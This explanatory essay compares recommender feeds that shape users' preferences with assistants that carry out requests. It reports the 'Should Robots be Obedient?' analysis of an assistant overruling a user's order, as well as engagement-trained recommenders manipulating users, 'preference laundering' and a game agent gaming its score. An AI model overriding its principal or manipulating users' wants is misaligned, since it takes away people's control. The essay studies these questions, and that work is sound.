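# Systems that change what users want and systems that do what users ask: how they differ in agency

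## Serving a user's wants and changing them

Software can take a user's wants as given and try to satisfy them, as a booking assistant does. It can also cause users to want things they did not want before, as critics often say video and social media feeds do. This difference raises the question of whether a system that changes what people want has more agency, roughly the capacity to act for goals, than one that does what they ask.

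A woman asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The assistant searches the fares, finds an early departure for £19 and buys the ticket. Her bank balance has changed and the train has one fewer free seat, but she still prefers cheap trains to expensive ones. Her request set the standard for success before the search began, so she can tell that the assistant failed if another train that day cost £15.

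A man who opens a video feed most evenings might like short news clips in January. The feed shows him plenty of them, and occasionally a video about a cheating scandal in chess, then a five-minute puzzle, then a grandmaster talking through a game. By June he wants hours of chess and finds the news clips thin. He could have skipped any of the videos, but the feed has changed what he wants, and he would now choose differently from the videos he was offered in January. He never asked for this change, so it can't be judged a success or failure against an earlier request. He is glad of the chess in June, though that much of it would have bored him in January.

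The booking assistant is a *request-executing system*: it takes its goal from the user's request and succeeds by fulfilling it. The feed is a *preference-shaping system* because its outputs change what its users want, whether or not it aims to do so. One system can be both. If someone asks an assistant to help her stop wanting cigarettes and it succeeds, it has executed a request by shaping a preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a less welcome combination, which it calls "preference laundering": a language model that has learned a user's values and weak spots might gradually move her preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them.

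### Preferences, choices and beliefs

A *preference* is a person's ranking of some outcomes over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and always compares one thing with another. A *choice* is an action, such as tapping on a video, and a *belief* is a view about the facts.

The three don't always change together. Suppose the woman learns that the £19 train takes five hours and asks for a faster one. Her choice has changed because a belief has changed, but she may still trade money against time as she did before. Or suppose the feed stops carrying news clips and the man watches chess because nothing better is on offer. His choices have changed, but he may still prefer news. In the chess case described above, his preference itself is meant to have changed. He knows what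 both kinds of video are like, both are available, and he now prefers chess to news.

Some economists reject this separation because they treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices. On their view, a lasting change in what the man watches is a change in his preferences. Their opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels mentalists, reply that preferences are states of mind, and that people have preferences about things they can never choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. The dispute matters here because feeds rely on records of users' choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation algorithms, revives the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that observing people's choices is not enough to learn what they prefer, and that we also need sources such as introspection and discussion. A record of what someone watched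 late at night doesn't show whether he is content with the habit or wishes he could drop it.

### How a feed picks what to show

A *recommender system* is an algorithm that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular person. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with search because a recommender often works without the explicit query that search needs. In the typical sequence the paper describes, moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts what may be billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and those with the highest scores go into the feed. Many systems then reorder the list so that it isn't all on one topic.

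The score usually reflects predicted *engagement*, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Early consumer recommenders, in the mid-2000s, mostly looked for items related to what a user had searched for or opened before. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), the large platforms later converged on behavioural signals such as dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that users may reply to a post because it made them angry, or keep watching out of temptation. Platforms know this, and Stray and colleagues report that many of them add other signals, including surveys. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time.

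Four terms from machine learning describe both such a system and the booking assistant. The *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its output in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores the result of an output. The *objective* is the quantity that developers build or train the system to maximise, often the sum of rewards over some period. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries outputs, and the training procedure scores the results and adjusts the policy so that outputs that earned more reward become more likely. Developers can reward an assistant for completed bookings or a feed for minutes watched. Much ranking needs only a model that predicts the next click, not reinforcement learning, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training for engagement over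 longer periods.

That paper also contains a compact model of the loop between a feed and its user. At each time step *t* the user's preferences are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, one for each feature an item can have. An item *x*ₜ is a list of the same length. The engagement value of the item to the user is the product of the two lists, multiplied feature by feature and summed:

value = *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ

The policy uses the history of what the user saw and picked to produce the next set of items, and the user picks one. The user's internal state, which includes *u*, then changes to a value that depends on the previous state and the items just shown.

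An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out. Let the first feature be "news" and the second "chess", so that a news clip is (1, 0) and a chess video is (0, 1). In January the man's preferences are (0.9, 0.2), so a news clip is worth 0.9 to him and a chess video 0.2. In June they are (0.3, 0.9). If the feed showed him news clips in January and chess videos in June, it scored 0.9 both times, even though his ranking had reversed. This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they call standard engagement metrics agnostic about preference change. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as he stayed engaged.

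The dominant account of recommenders in the research literature helps to explain why people describe feeds and assistants in the same words. As Khosrowi and Beck (2026) summarise it in *Like It or Not*, recommenders estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. On this account, the feed serves wants just as the booking assistant does, but without waiting for a request. Khosrowi and Beck think this justification fails. The chess case shows a simple difficulty with it, since one would have to say whether the feed served the user's preferences in January or those in June.

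### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether a system changes preferences is a causal question. Answering it means comparing what the man wants in June with what he would have wanted had he never opened the feed. Perhaps a colleague would have taught him chess anyway. Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences, and the same is surely true of a newspaper or a school library. This influence isn't always grounds for complaint, since the man may be pleased that the feed made him a chess player. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that users may welcome a shift that a recommender causes, and they argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. That also requires learning what the user wants to want.

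A system can change what a user wants without aiming to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* retells a stock example from the philosophy of action of doing something without aiming at it. You come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar. You meant to turn on the light, but not to alert him. Similarly, a feed's output can be described as "showing the user the video he is most likely to finish" or as "turning him into a chess fan". If the feed's objective mentions only the first, the second may be a by-product.

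It is doubtful that a ranking algorithm intends anything in the way a person does, so it is useful to have a test that doesn't require a mind. A system's influence is *goal-directed* if the system would adjust it when users responded to it differently; otherwise it is a side effect. Suppose a video feed leads people towards chess, and those who take it up begin to watch less video overall. If the feed would then stop leading people towards chess, there is some reason to say that it had been steering them. If it would carry on as before, the chess habit was a side effect. The system's aim can also differ from its owner's. A company might try to create a chess audience with a crude click predictor that has no such target, and a company with no interest in users' tastes might train a system that ends up steering them.

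Whether aiming to change preferences makes a system more of an agent than one that executes requests depends on what agency is, and accounts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the performance of intentional actions, which on the standard theory requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. On other accounts, simple organisms without mental representations can genuinely act. A useful working definition of agency is the capacity to act for goals, because it leaves open whether having a goal requires mental states, planning or only adaptive behaviour.

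Even on that loose definition, a large effect on what a person wants doesn't show that a system has more agency. A head injury can change a person's wants more deeply than any feed, and it has no goals. Having a goal doesn't show greater agency either, because the booking assistant has one too and may do more to reach it. It can compare two single tickets with a return, notice that a fare has sold out, and try again when the payment fails, while a simple feed scores a list of candidates and stops. Someone could argue, however, that deliberately changing a person takes a model of that person and a plan that runs over weeks, and that booking a ticket takes neither. If that were true, goal-directed influence on preferences would be good evidence of greater agency. The answer depends mainly on whether it is true, which is partly an empirical question about how such systems work.

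The word "shape" makes it easy to confuse three claims: that a system changed what its users want, that it aimed to do so, and that it has greater agency than a system that does what users ask. Finding that a feed made people into chess fans supports only the first claim. Evidence for the second could come from the system's objective and training, or from how its outputs change when users respond differently. The third requires that evidence and also an argument about what agency consists in.

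### Where the question came from

Political theorists were writing about how people's wants are changed well before recommender systems existed. In the 1950s, Robert Dahl and other scholars of American democracy studied power through behaviour, and considered a person powerful if they prevailed when a decision was contested. Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010) describes how later writers expanded this view of power to include control over which issues come up for decision and then, with Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the ability to get people to want what suits the powerful.

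The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more practical version of the worry in 2008 with *Nudge*. A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or much changing their costs. The usual example is putting the fruit at eye level in a canteen. Defenders say that nudges leave people free to choose otherwise. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). That debate was mainly about choices. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that it must also cover preferences, because behaviour and preferences influence each other, and people often come to like something after they start doing it. Someone who takes the fruit every day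 because it is nearest may end up wanting fruit, in which case the canteen has changed what she wants as well as what she eats.

AI researchers took up the question in the late 2010s. Carroll and colleagues cite papers from 2017, 2020 and 2021 for the claim that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over long periods have an incentive to manipulate their users, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Franklin and colleagues extended the concern to AI design in general. They wrote that it is futile to align machines with human preferences, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed in 2019, without acknowledging that the machines can change those preferences. They called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how this happens. There was little evidence from real users then. Carroll and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, and they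 noted that nobody had yet measured how much systems influence preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice.

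## What counts as changing what someone wants

To measure how much a feed changes its users' preferences, researchers have to separate changes in preference from other changes that look the same in the data. For example, a café's app might show that a customer ordered tea every day in March and coffee every day in May. Perhaps only the prices changed, or she learned something about the coffee, or she came to like coffee more. She might also have changed her mind about which drinks she wants to like, although that would be harder to spot.

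### Four changes behind the same click

The simplest way to change someone's choice without changing what they want is to change a price. A café sells tea at £3 and coffee at £4, and a customer buys tea. When the café cuts coffee to £2, she switches. She already preferred coffee at £2 to tea at £3, so only her choice has changed, and she would go back to tea if the old price returned. Some buyers treat a high price as a sign of quality, so for them a new price also changes a belief.

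A film review usually influences choices by changing beliefs. A man wants to see a comedy on Saturday, and a review convinces him that the one he picked isn't funny, so he books another. His desire to laugh is as strong as before. One way to check this is to imagine him learning that the reviewer had confused two films with the same title. He would then return to his first choice.

Someone who finds coffee bitter drinks it for months because the office has nothing else, and ends up looking forward to it. Her new taste doesn't rest on a factual mistake that someone could correct, so it doesn't disappear easily. She has acquired a new *first-order desire*, which Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as a desire to do a certain thing. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a desire, which is directed at one object, from a preference, which compares several. If she had also come to like tea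 more by the same amount, both desires would be stronger, but her preference between the two drinks would be unchanged.

In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have. Consider a man who downloads a betting app for the free bets and a year later wants to gamble every evening. He hates the urge and wishes it would go away. His first-order desire has changed, but his second-order desire has not.

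Frankfurt's own example was drug addiction. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare two addicts who both want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. According to course notes from Pomona College, neither has free will on Frankfurt's account, because free will requires acting on the desire you want to act on. The unwilling addict acts against her preference, and the wanton has no preference. A betting app's records could be identical for an unwilling gambler, a wanton and a gambler who is delighted with his hobby.

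In a religious conversion, the second-order desire may change first. A man who loves bacon joins a religion that forbids it. In the first week he craves bacon as much as ever, but now he wishes he didn't. If he gives in fairly often, his shopping may hardly change, so a record of his purchases might not show a major change in him. Conversion isn't purely a change of desire either, because he has also acquired beliefs, such as that God forbids bacon. If he lost his faith, he might stop minding the craving.

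Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*, and they name the ways the two can combine. Someone who likes a film and is happy to like it has a "righteous pleasure", while someone who wishes she didn't like it has a "guilty pleasure". Someone who hates exercise and is ashamed of hating it has a "guilty hatred". They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger bar may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness might change both. *Recommended Selves* claims that feeds influence who people are as well as what they do, and feeds would come closest to this by changing meta-preferences, if they can.

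Better analysis of clicks won't fully solve the problem. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that nobody can work out both how rational a person is and what she prefers just by observing her, without adding normative assumptions. The gambler's year of nightly bets, for example, is equally consistent with his loving betting and acting sensibly on that preference, or with his preferring to stop but repeatedly failing.

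Asking the man whether he wants to bet would help, though people don't always answer honestly and the wording of a question can sway them. Franklin and colleagues say that industry has largely dropped systems that use ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. This makes sense for a company that only needs to know whether the man will bet tomorrow, but it discards some of the best evidence about whether he wants to.

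### Wants that fit what is available

A feed can also affect wants by leaving things out. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he lost interest in them only because he believed he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

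Elster calls a want that has adjusted to the available options an *adaptive preference*. The usual theory of collective choice, as Elster (1986) describes it, does not allow for such wants because it takes people's preferences as given and assumes that the available options have no causal effect on them.

The same thing could happen on a feed without any persuasion. Suppose a platform stops showing local news because few people finish the clips. A woman who misses them at first might decide a few months later that local news was always dull. She would then sincerely tell a survey that she is happy with her feed. But the platform couldn't use her answer to justify dropping the news, because dropping it led her to answer that way.

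People also adjust their wants on purpose, often wisely. A runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming and works at enjoying it. Elster calls this *character planning* and doesn't think it threatens autonomy, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three suggested differences in Elster's work and rejects them all. One is that the fox's change is purely causal, but the runner's change has causes too. Another is that the fox's change happens without his awareness, but a desire for sleep can also arise unconsciously, and nobody thinks less of it for that.

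Elster's remaining suggestion is that a drive moves the fox while a meta-preference guides the runner. This sounds better, and it fits Frankfurt's picture. Colburn answers that a desire has no special authority merely because it is second-order. He uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel so disobedient. If that wish wins, it would be odd to say that she has taken charge of her life, since the wish may have adapted to the few options open to an independent woman where she lives.

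Colburn's own test is whether the true explanation of a want has to stay hidden from the person to remain the explanation. He borrows a case in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People leave wanting ice cream and think they want it for its merits. If they found out about the frames, they would either come up with other reasons for wanting it or start to see the want as an alien craving. Either way, the old explanation would no longer be the right one. The fox is in the same position, while the runner knows why she swims. The fox can't go on rejecting the grapes for being sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

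The man whose feed turned him into a chess fan probably passes this test. If he learned that the system had tried chess on him because similar viewers finished chess videos, he could still say that he watches because the games are beautiful. The woman who stopped liking local news would find it harder to keep her opinion once she knew where it came from.

Sandven argues against Elster in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) that there is no basic conflict between adapting your desires to what you can achieve and being autonomous or rational. That seems right about much of ordinary life, including the runner's. But it doesn't settle the feed case, where the platform that benefits from the user's contentment also chose what to take away.

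### When there was no earlier want

In the examples so far, each person already had a want that could be changed. But many psychologists and behavioural economists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for one. A woman who has never thought about either place may say she would rather spend a week in Norway than in Portugal because the question came with a photograph of a fjord. She had no earlier ranking of the two for the photograph to change.

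This matters for recommenders because their designers often speak of *revealing* preferences, as if the preferences already existed and the system only had to draw them out. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a paper on the economics of recommenders, uses that language but also allows for preference construction, in which interacting with the recommender helps form the preference. Franklin and colleagues add that people in unfamiliar situations often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on who they are with and how someone presents the issue.

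Not all preferences are constructed this way. Someone who has taken her coffee black every morning for twenty years has a preference before the waiter asks. The constructive view is most convincing for new things, but feeds show people new things all the time. Carroll and colleagues, who model each user's preferences as a list of numbers, concede that this approach is limiting and assumes that fixed preferences exist.

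Suppose a teenager has no opinion about guitar music in January, and then her feed plays her some. The feed hasn't replaced an earlier want, but it may have led her to want something in June that she wouldn't otherwise have wanted. We can't tell how large that effect is from her January preferences.

### Influence compared with what?

Even people with settled tastes change without a feed's influence, as they grow older, move house, make friends and get bored. Measuring how much a feed has changed someone therefore requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can alter the result a lot.

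The chess fan's invented score for chess rose from 0.2 in January to 0.9 in June. Suppose it would have reached 0.5 without the feed, because a colleague would have got him interested anyway. Suppose also that he would settle on 0.6 if he knew all the relevant facts and thought calmly about how he wants to spend his evenings.

| Baseline | Chess score | June score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| What he wanted in January | 0.2 | 0.7 |
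| What he would have wanted in June without the feed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| What he would endorse on reflection | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Only 0.4 of the 0.7 is an effect of the feed in the ordinary causal sense, because the colleague would have produced the other 0.3. The reflective figure measures the gap between his score and the score he would endorse on reflection. If he would endorse a score of 1, the gap would be minus 0.1, and he would complain that he doesn't care about chess enough.

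The January baseline is easy to understand and doesn't require guessing what people would have wanted without the feed. Carroll and colleagues use it but call it very crude. It counts all learning as damage, and a system that minimised change from that baseline would try to keep people as they were. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that faithfully served his current taste would never show him a mushroom recipe, and he would keep a dislike he wants to lose.

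The no-feed baseline accounts for changes that come from growing up or from colleagues. But it relies on the *natural shift*, the change that would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe directly in someone who used it. Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal user who has access to all content, can take it all in, and has full control over how his preferences develop. Since no such person exists, they substitute a user whose feed picks items at random. Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift but think this version falls short. A man who spends his evenings watching randomly chosen videos is still using a feed, and he isn't living as he would have without the app.

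Even a perfect estimate of the natural shift would leave a problem, because what would have happened anyway isn't always good. If the man's friends would have drawn him into gambling, and the feed got him interested in chess instead, that change would count as interference under the natural-shift baseline. It is also unclear what "without the feed" means once everyone around him uses one, since the colleague may have picked up chess from the same app.

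The choice between these two baselines may matter less in practice than the example suggests. Carroll and colleagues scored four simulated recommenders against users' initial preferences and then against the preferences a random feed would have produced, and the four ranked in the same order both times. This is weak evidence, since the users were simulated and the researchers had trained two of the four recommenders to do well on both measures.

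Reflective endorsement seems central because it depends on the person's own judgment, but we can't work out what she would endorse on reflection until we know what kind of reflection she respects. Philosophers and economists have often defined a person's real interests as what she would want after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel most themselves in the emotional parts of their lives, and they would reject the verdict of a calm, fully informed version of themselves.

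It also matters when the man reflects. In January he might have thought 0.3 was enough chess, while in June he might endorse 0.9. If months on the feed have influenced the standard he now judges by, the feed partly caused his approval. Friedman's obedient wife is an extreme case of the same problem.

### Wanting one's wants to change

People care about how their preferences change as well as what those preferences become. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes *preference-change preferences*. A woman who signs up for an Italian course expects it to make her want things she doesn't want now, perhaps to read Italian novels or spend a summer in Bologna. The teacher is openly trying to bring this about. If someone had instead given her the same wants by hypnosis while she slept, she might have been horrified to find out.

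If a woman wants to love Italian novels, a course that teaches her to love them seems harmless and hypnosis doesn't, because she consented only to the course. Her wish to love the novels is a meta-preference, a preference about what she prefers, while her wish to get there by study and not by hypnosis is a preference-change preference, a preference about how her preferences change.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders could ask for consent in a similar way. If a system could predict how an item would change a user, it could tell her before showing her the item. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so they can avoid some of the reactions it might provoke. They also suggest that a system could show users the preferences it has inferred and let them disagree. Someone who watched several 1970s musicals one week could say the musicals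 don't reflect her taste, and the system would treat that week as an anomaly.

The proposal would be hard to put into practice because a recommender would need to predict changes that researchers struggle to measure even after they happen. Ashton and Franklin also note that a recommender required to respect meta-preferences could try to change those first, and then obtain consent for whatever it did next. They don't know how easy this would be.

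Consent is also less informative for some changes than for others. The Italian student has a fair idea of what she is getting into, because she has met people who speak Italian and love Italy. Someone who agrees to a change in what she values most may have little idea of what life will be like afterwards. We should probably give her agreement some weight, but less than the student's. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference, so a faint wish to like opera doesn't entitle a music app to stop playing someone the pop songs she loves.

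### Preference, choice and welfare

These distinctions help explain a broader complaint about recommender research. Khosrowi and Beck reject the usual defence of recommenders, which is that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her better off. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most of its research lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. In their view, researchers instead refer vaguely to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

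The unwilling gambler is a good test of the complaint. A system that predicts his bets perfectly has learned something true about him, but its accuracy is not evidence that it has learned a preference he would be better off satisfying. An engineer might reply that most recommendations are nothing like gambling, and that picking a song and playing it to the end is decent evidence of liking it. This is fair for a single song but less persuasive for a year of listening, during which the recommendations may have changed the taste that the system uses to judge them.

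Some researchers have begun to design recommenders that account for users' welfare. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) considers everyday choices such as restaurants and routes. It defines a user's welfare as the net utility she gets and sets out two criteria for a recommender to check before it suggests anything. If a suggestion seems unlikely to help, the system should withhold it and either let her choose for herself or offer a safer option. This avoids treating every accepted suggestion as a success. The approach is easiest to apply to choices such as a route to work, where the suggestion changes little about the traveller's tastes.

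## How much agency it takes to carry out a request

A calculator given 17 × 23 has nothing to decide, because it follows a fixed procedure to the only correct answer, 391. An AI agent that spends an afternoon repairing a company's software also carries out a request, but it may choose hundreds of steps that nobody asked for individually. Systems that do what their users ask can therefore differ greatly in how much they have to work out for themselves.

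### From a calculator to an agent that plans

Suppose a woman who is moving to Sheffield searches a property website for one-bedroom flats there under £700 a month. She has set the city, the size and the price limit. The site determines which listings match and what order they appear in, and she reads them and decides the rest. If the results are poor, she changes the search.

Next she types "find me a cheap flat" to an AI assistant. She has specified much less this time, since she hasn't said how cheap, where or by when. The assistant can ask her or guess from what it knows about her. If it guesses, it can fail in a way the search couldn't. It could check every listing in the city without a mistake and still recommend a flat she would never live in, because it misjudged what she meant.

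Given the same request, an agent with access to her email and calendar could write to landlords, fit viewings around her shifts and arrange another when someone cancels. She still sets the aim and any limits, such as a budget, but the agent picks the steps and changes them when something goes wrong. If she also gives it a page of requirements, it will have to guess less than the assistant did, even though it has to plan far more.

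*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, calls this kind of freedom autonomy in means and contrasts it with autonomy in ends, which a system would have if it generated its own goals. Autonomy in means comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to temperature using fixed thresholds and has no model of what heating does. A self-driving car models how steering and braking will change its position and speed. Some robotic grippers also revise their own rules for grasping after a failure. All these machines work towards goals that people gave them.

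### What "a cheap flat" could mean

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could aim at when it acts for someone: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. An example of four flats, with invented figures, shows how much the choice of aim can affect what the woman gets.

| Flat | Rent per month | Heating per month | Journey to work | Target that selects it |
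|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village studio | £450 | £60 | 90 minutes | Instructions |
| Draughty one-bedroom | £650 | £140 | 20 minutes | Intentions |
| Loft with a terrace | £950 | £90 | 10 minutes | Revealed preferences |
| Insulated one-bedroom | £690 | £50 | 20 minutes | Informed preferences |

A system that takes her *instructions* literally picks the village studio because it is the cheapest option. Gabriel compares this literalism with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an artificial player trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

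The studio doesn't fit her *intentions*. She meant a low-rent flat within reach of her new job, so the draughty one-bedroom fits best. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between instructions and intentions, though closing it may take a thorough understanding of language and culture. Her intentions may also be incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans that people leave partly blank and fill in later. For example, she may not have thought about whether she would take a ground-floor flat.

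If she has spent three evenings looking at photographs of lofts, her *revealed preferences*, the ones her behaviour suggests, could point to the loft. Gabriel objects that people often choose things that harm them, and that their choices are informative only about situations they have faced. She has never rented a flat on her new salary. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), efforts to align AI systems nonetheless rely heavily on what users' choices suggest they want. An assistant that recommends the loft because of her browsing is treating her much as a video feed would, although she, unlike the feed's user, can complain that she asked for somewhere cheap.

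Her *informed preferences* are those she would have if she were rational and knew the facts. She hasn't thought about heating. With heating included, the draughty flat costs £790 a month and the insulated one £740, so she would choose the insulated one if she knew. Most people would be glad if an assistant noticed this. But Gabriel points out that someone can be rational and fully informed in this sense and still want to harm herself or others.

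A system that served her *interests* or moral *values* might reject all four flats. If she has been lonely whenever she lived alone, a system aiming at her well-being might find her a room in a shared house, though she didn't ask for one. If the landlord of the insulated flat were unlawfully evicting a family to make room for her, a system guided by values might leave that flat off the list even though it suited her best. Gabriel favours principles that let the user direct the system to some extent but limit what it may do, though he finds it hard to say what those principles should be and who is entitled to choose them.

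As the system moves from following the woman's instructions towards serving her interests, her words determine less of what it aims for, and it has to rely more on its own estimate of her or on a view about what is good for people. She could reasonably describe the draughty flat, the insulated flat and perhaps even the studio as what she asked for.

### When disobedience serves the user better

People give bad orders as well as vague ones. Software has corrected for this since at least 1970, when a package called "Do What I Mean" fixed programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out mathematically when a system should follow an order and when it should follow its estimate of what the person wants.

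In their model, a human gives an order at each step and a robot, their word for any autonomous system, decides whether to carry it out. Both receive the same reward. The human knows how much each feature of an option is worth to her, but the robot has to learn this from her orders. An option's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, as in the model of the feed user described earlier. The human usually orders good options but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders option *a* is proportional to

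exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*)

where *Q*(*a*) is the option's value to her and *β* measures how erratic she is. When *β* is close to zero, she almost always orders the best option. When it is very large, she orders at random.

An obedient robot does whatever its user orders. Another kind of robot estimates her preference weights from all her orders so far and takes the option that is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues define this second robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it can expect to earn over following the order. They prove that the optimal robot never has a negative advantage, provided its model of the human is right. It can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it has evidence that another option is better. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, although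 it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

Suppose the woman picks one new flat to view each evening, and an assistant books the viewing. After a month, the assistant estimates that her weights are 0.7 for low rent and 0.6 for a short journey. One night she is tired and picks a flat that scores 0.2 for rent and 0.3 for the journey, although another scores 0.6 and 0.5:

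the flat she picked = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32

the other flat = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.72

If the weights are right and complete, she has made a mistake, and the assistant would leave her 0.40 better off by booking the other flat. But she may have picked the first because it has no stairs and her father uses a wheelchair. The assistant has no feature for stairs. If step-free access is worth 0.9 to her, the flat she picked is worth 1.22, and overruling her would leave her 0.50 worse off.

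Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the models did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, and they still did better than robots that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

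Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each order separately, it finds the weights that best explain the order and checks whether the order is the best choice under those weights. If the robot has the right features, the order nearly always passes this check, so frequent failures are a sign that the model is incomplete and that the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err towards obedience.

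These results come from simulated humans who make random mistakes, and the paper includes the caveat that real people are not like that. A real assistant could also ask the woman about the flat, which isn't possible in the model. More importantly for a comparison with feeds, her preferences never change in the model, and the robot has no interests apart from hers. Within those limits, the results show that a system can refuse an order without having a goal of its own, since the assistant that books the other flat is still trying to get her what she wants.

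### Working under someone's authority

Most machines that act for people work under closer supervision than the robots in this model. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, a philosophical paper on self-driving cars and military robots, calls this kind of agency "supervised and deferential". Such a machine uses representations of its surroundings to pursue a goal while following certain rules, and some authority watches over it and can stop it or take control. A self-driving car, for example, operates only within a limited domain. It represents the road through its sensors and follows traffic law, and the person in the seat or the company's engineers can intervene.

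Nyholm compares the car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is supervised, but playing was her own idea. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, she is working towards his goal, even if she does nearly all the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because it doesn't decide to go to the grocery store. Nyholm adds that the traveller may set the goal while the car company determines the means. Similarly, the woman wants a flat, but the company that built her agent may have decided which landlords it contacts first.

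Nyholm concludes that the car and the humans are collaborating. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that such machines have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Two people who go for a walk together each intend that they walk together. A passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about the two of them. Köhler compares these machines to horses that carry riders or dogs that search for drugs, which are agents that people use as instruments. He and Nyholm disagree about how to explain who is responsible for a crash, but on both accounts a machine can have skill and discretion while a human supplies the purpose.

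### How long the tasks are, and who sets them

The best-known measurements of how much AI systems can do on their own come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

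An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon is also much shorter if the required success rate is above 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours for 80% success.

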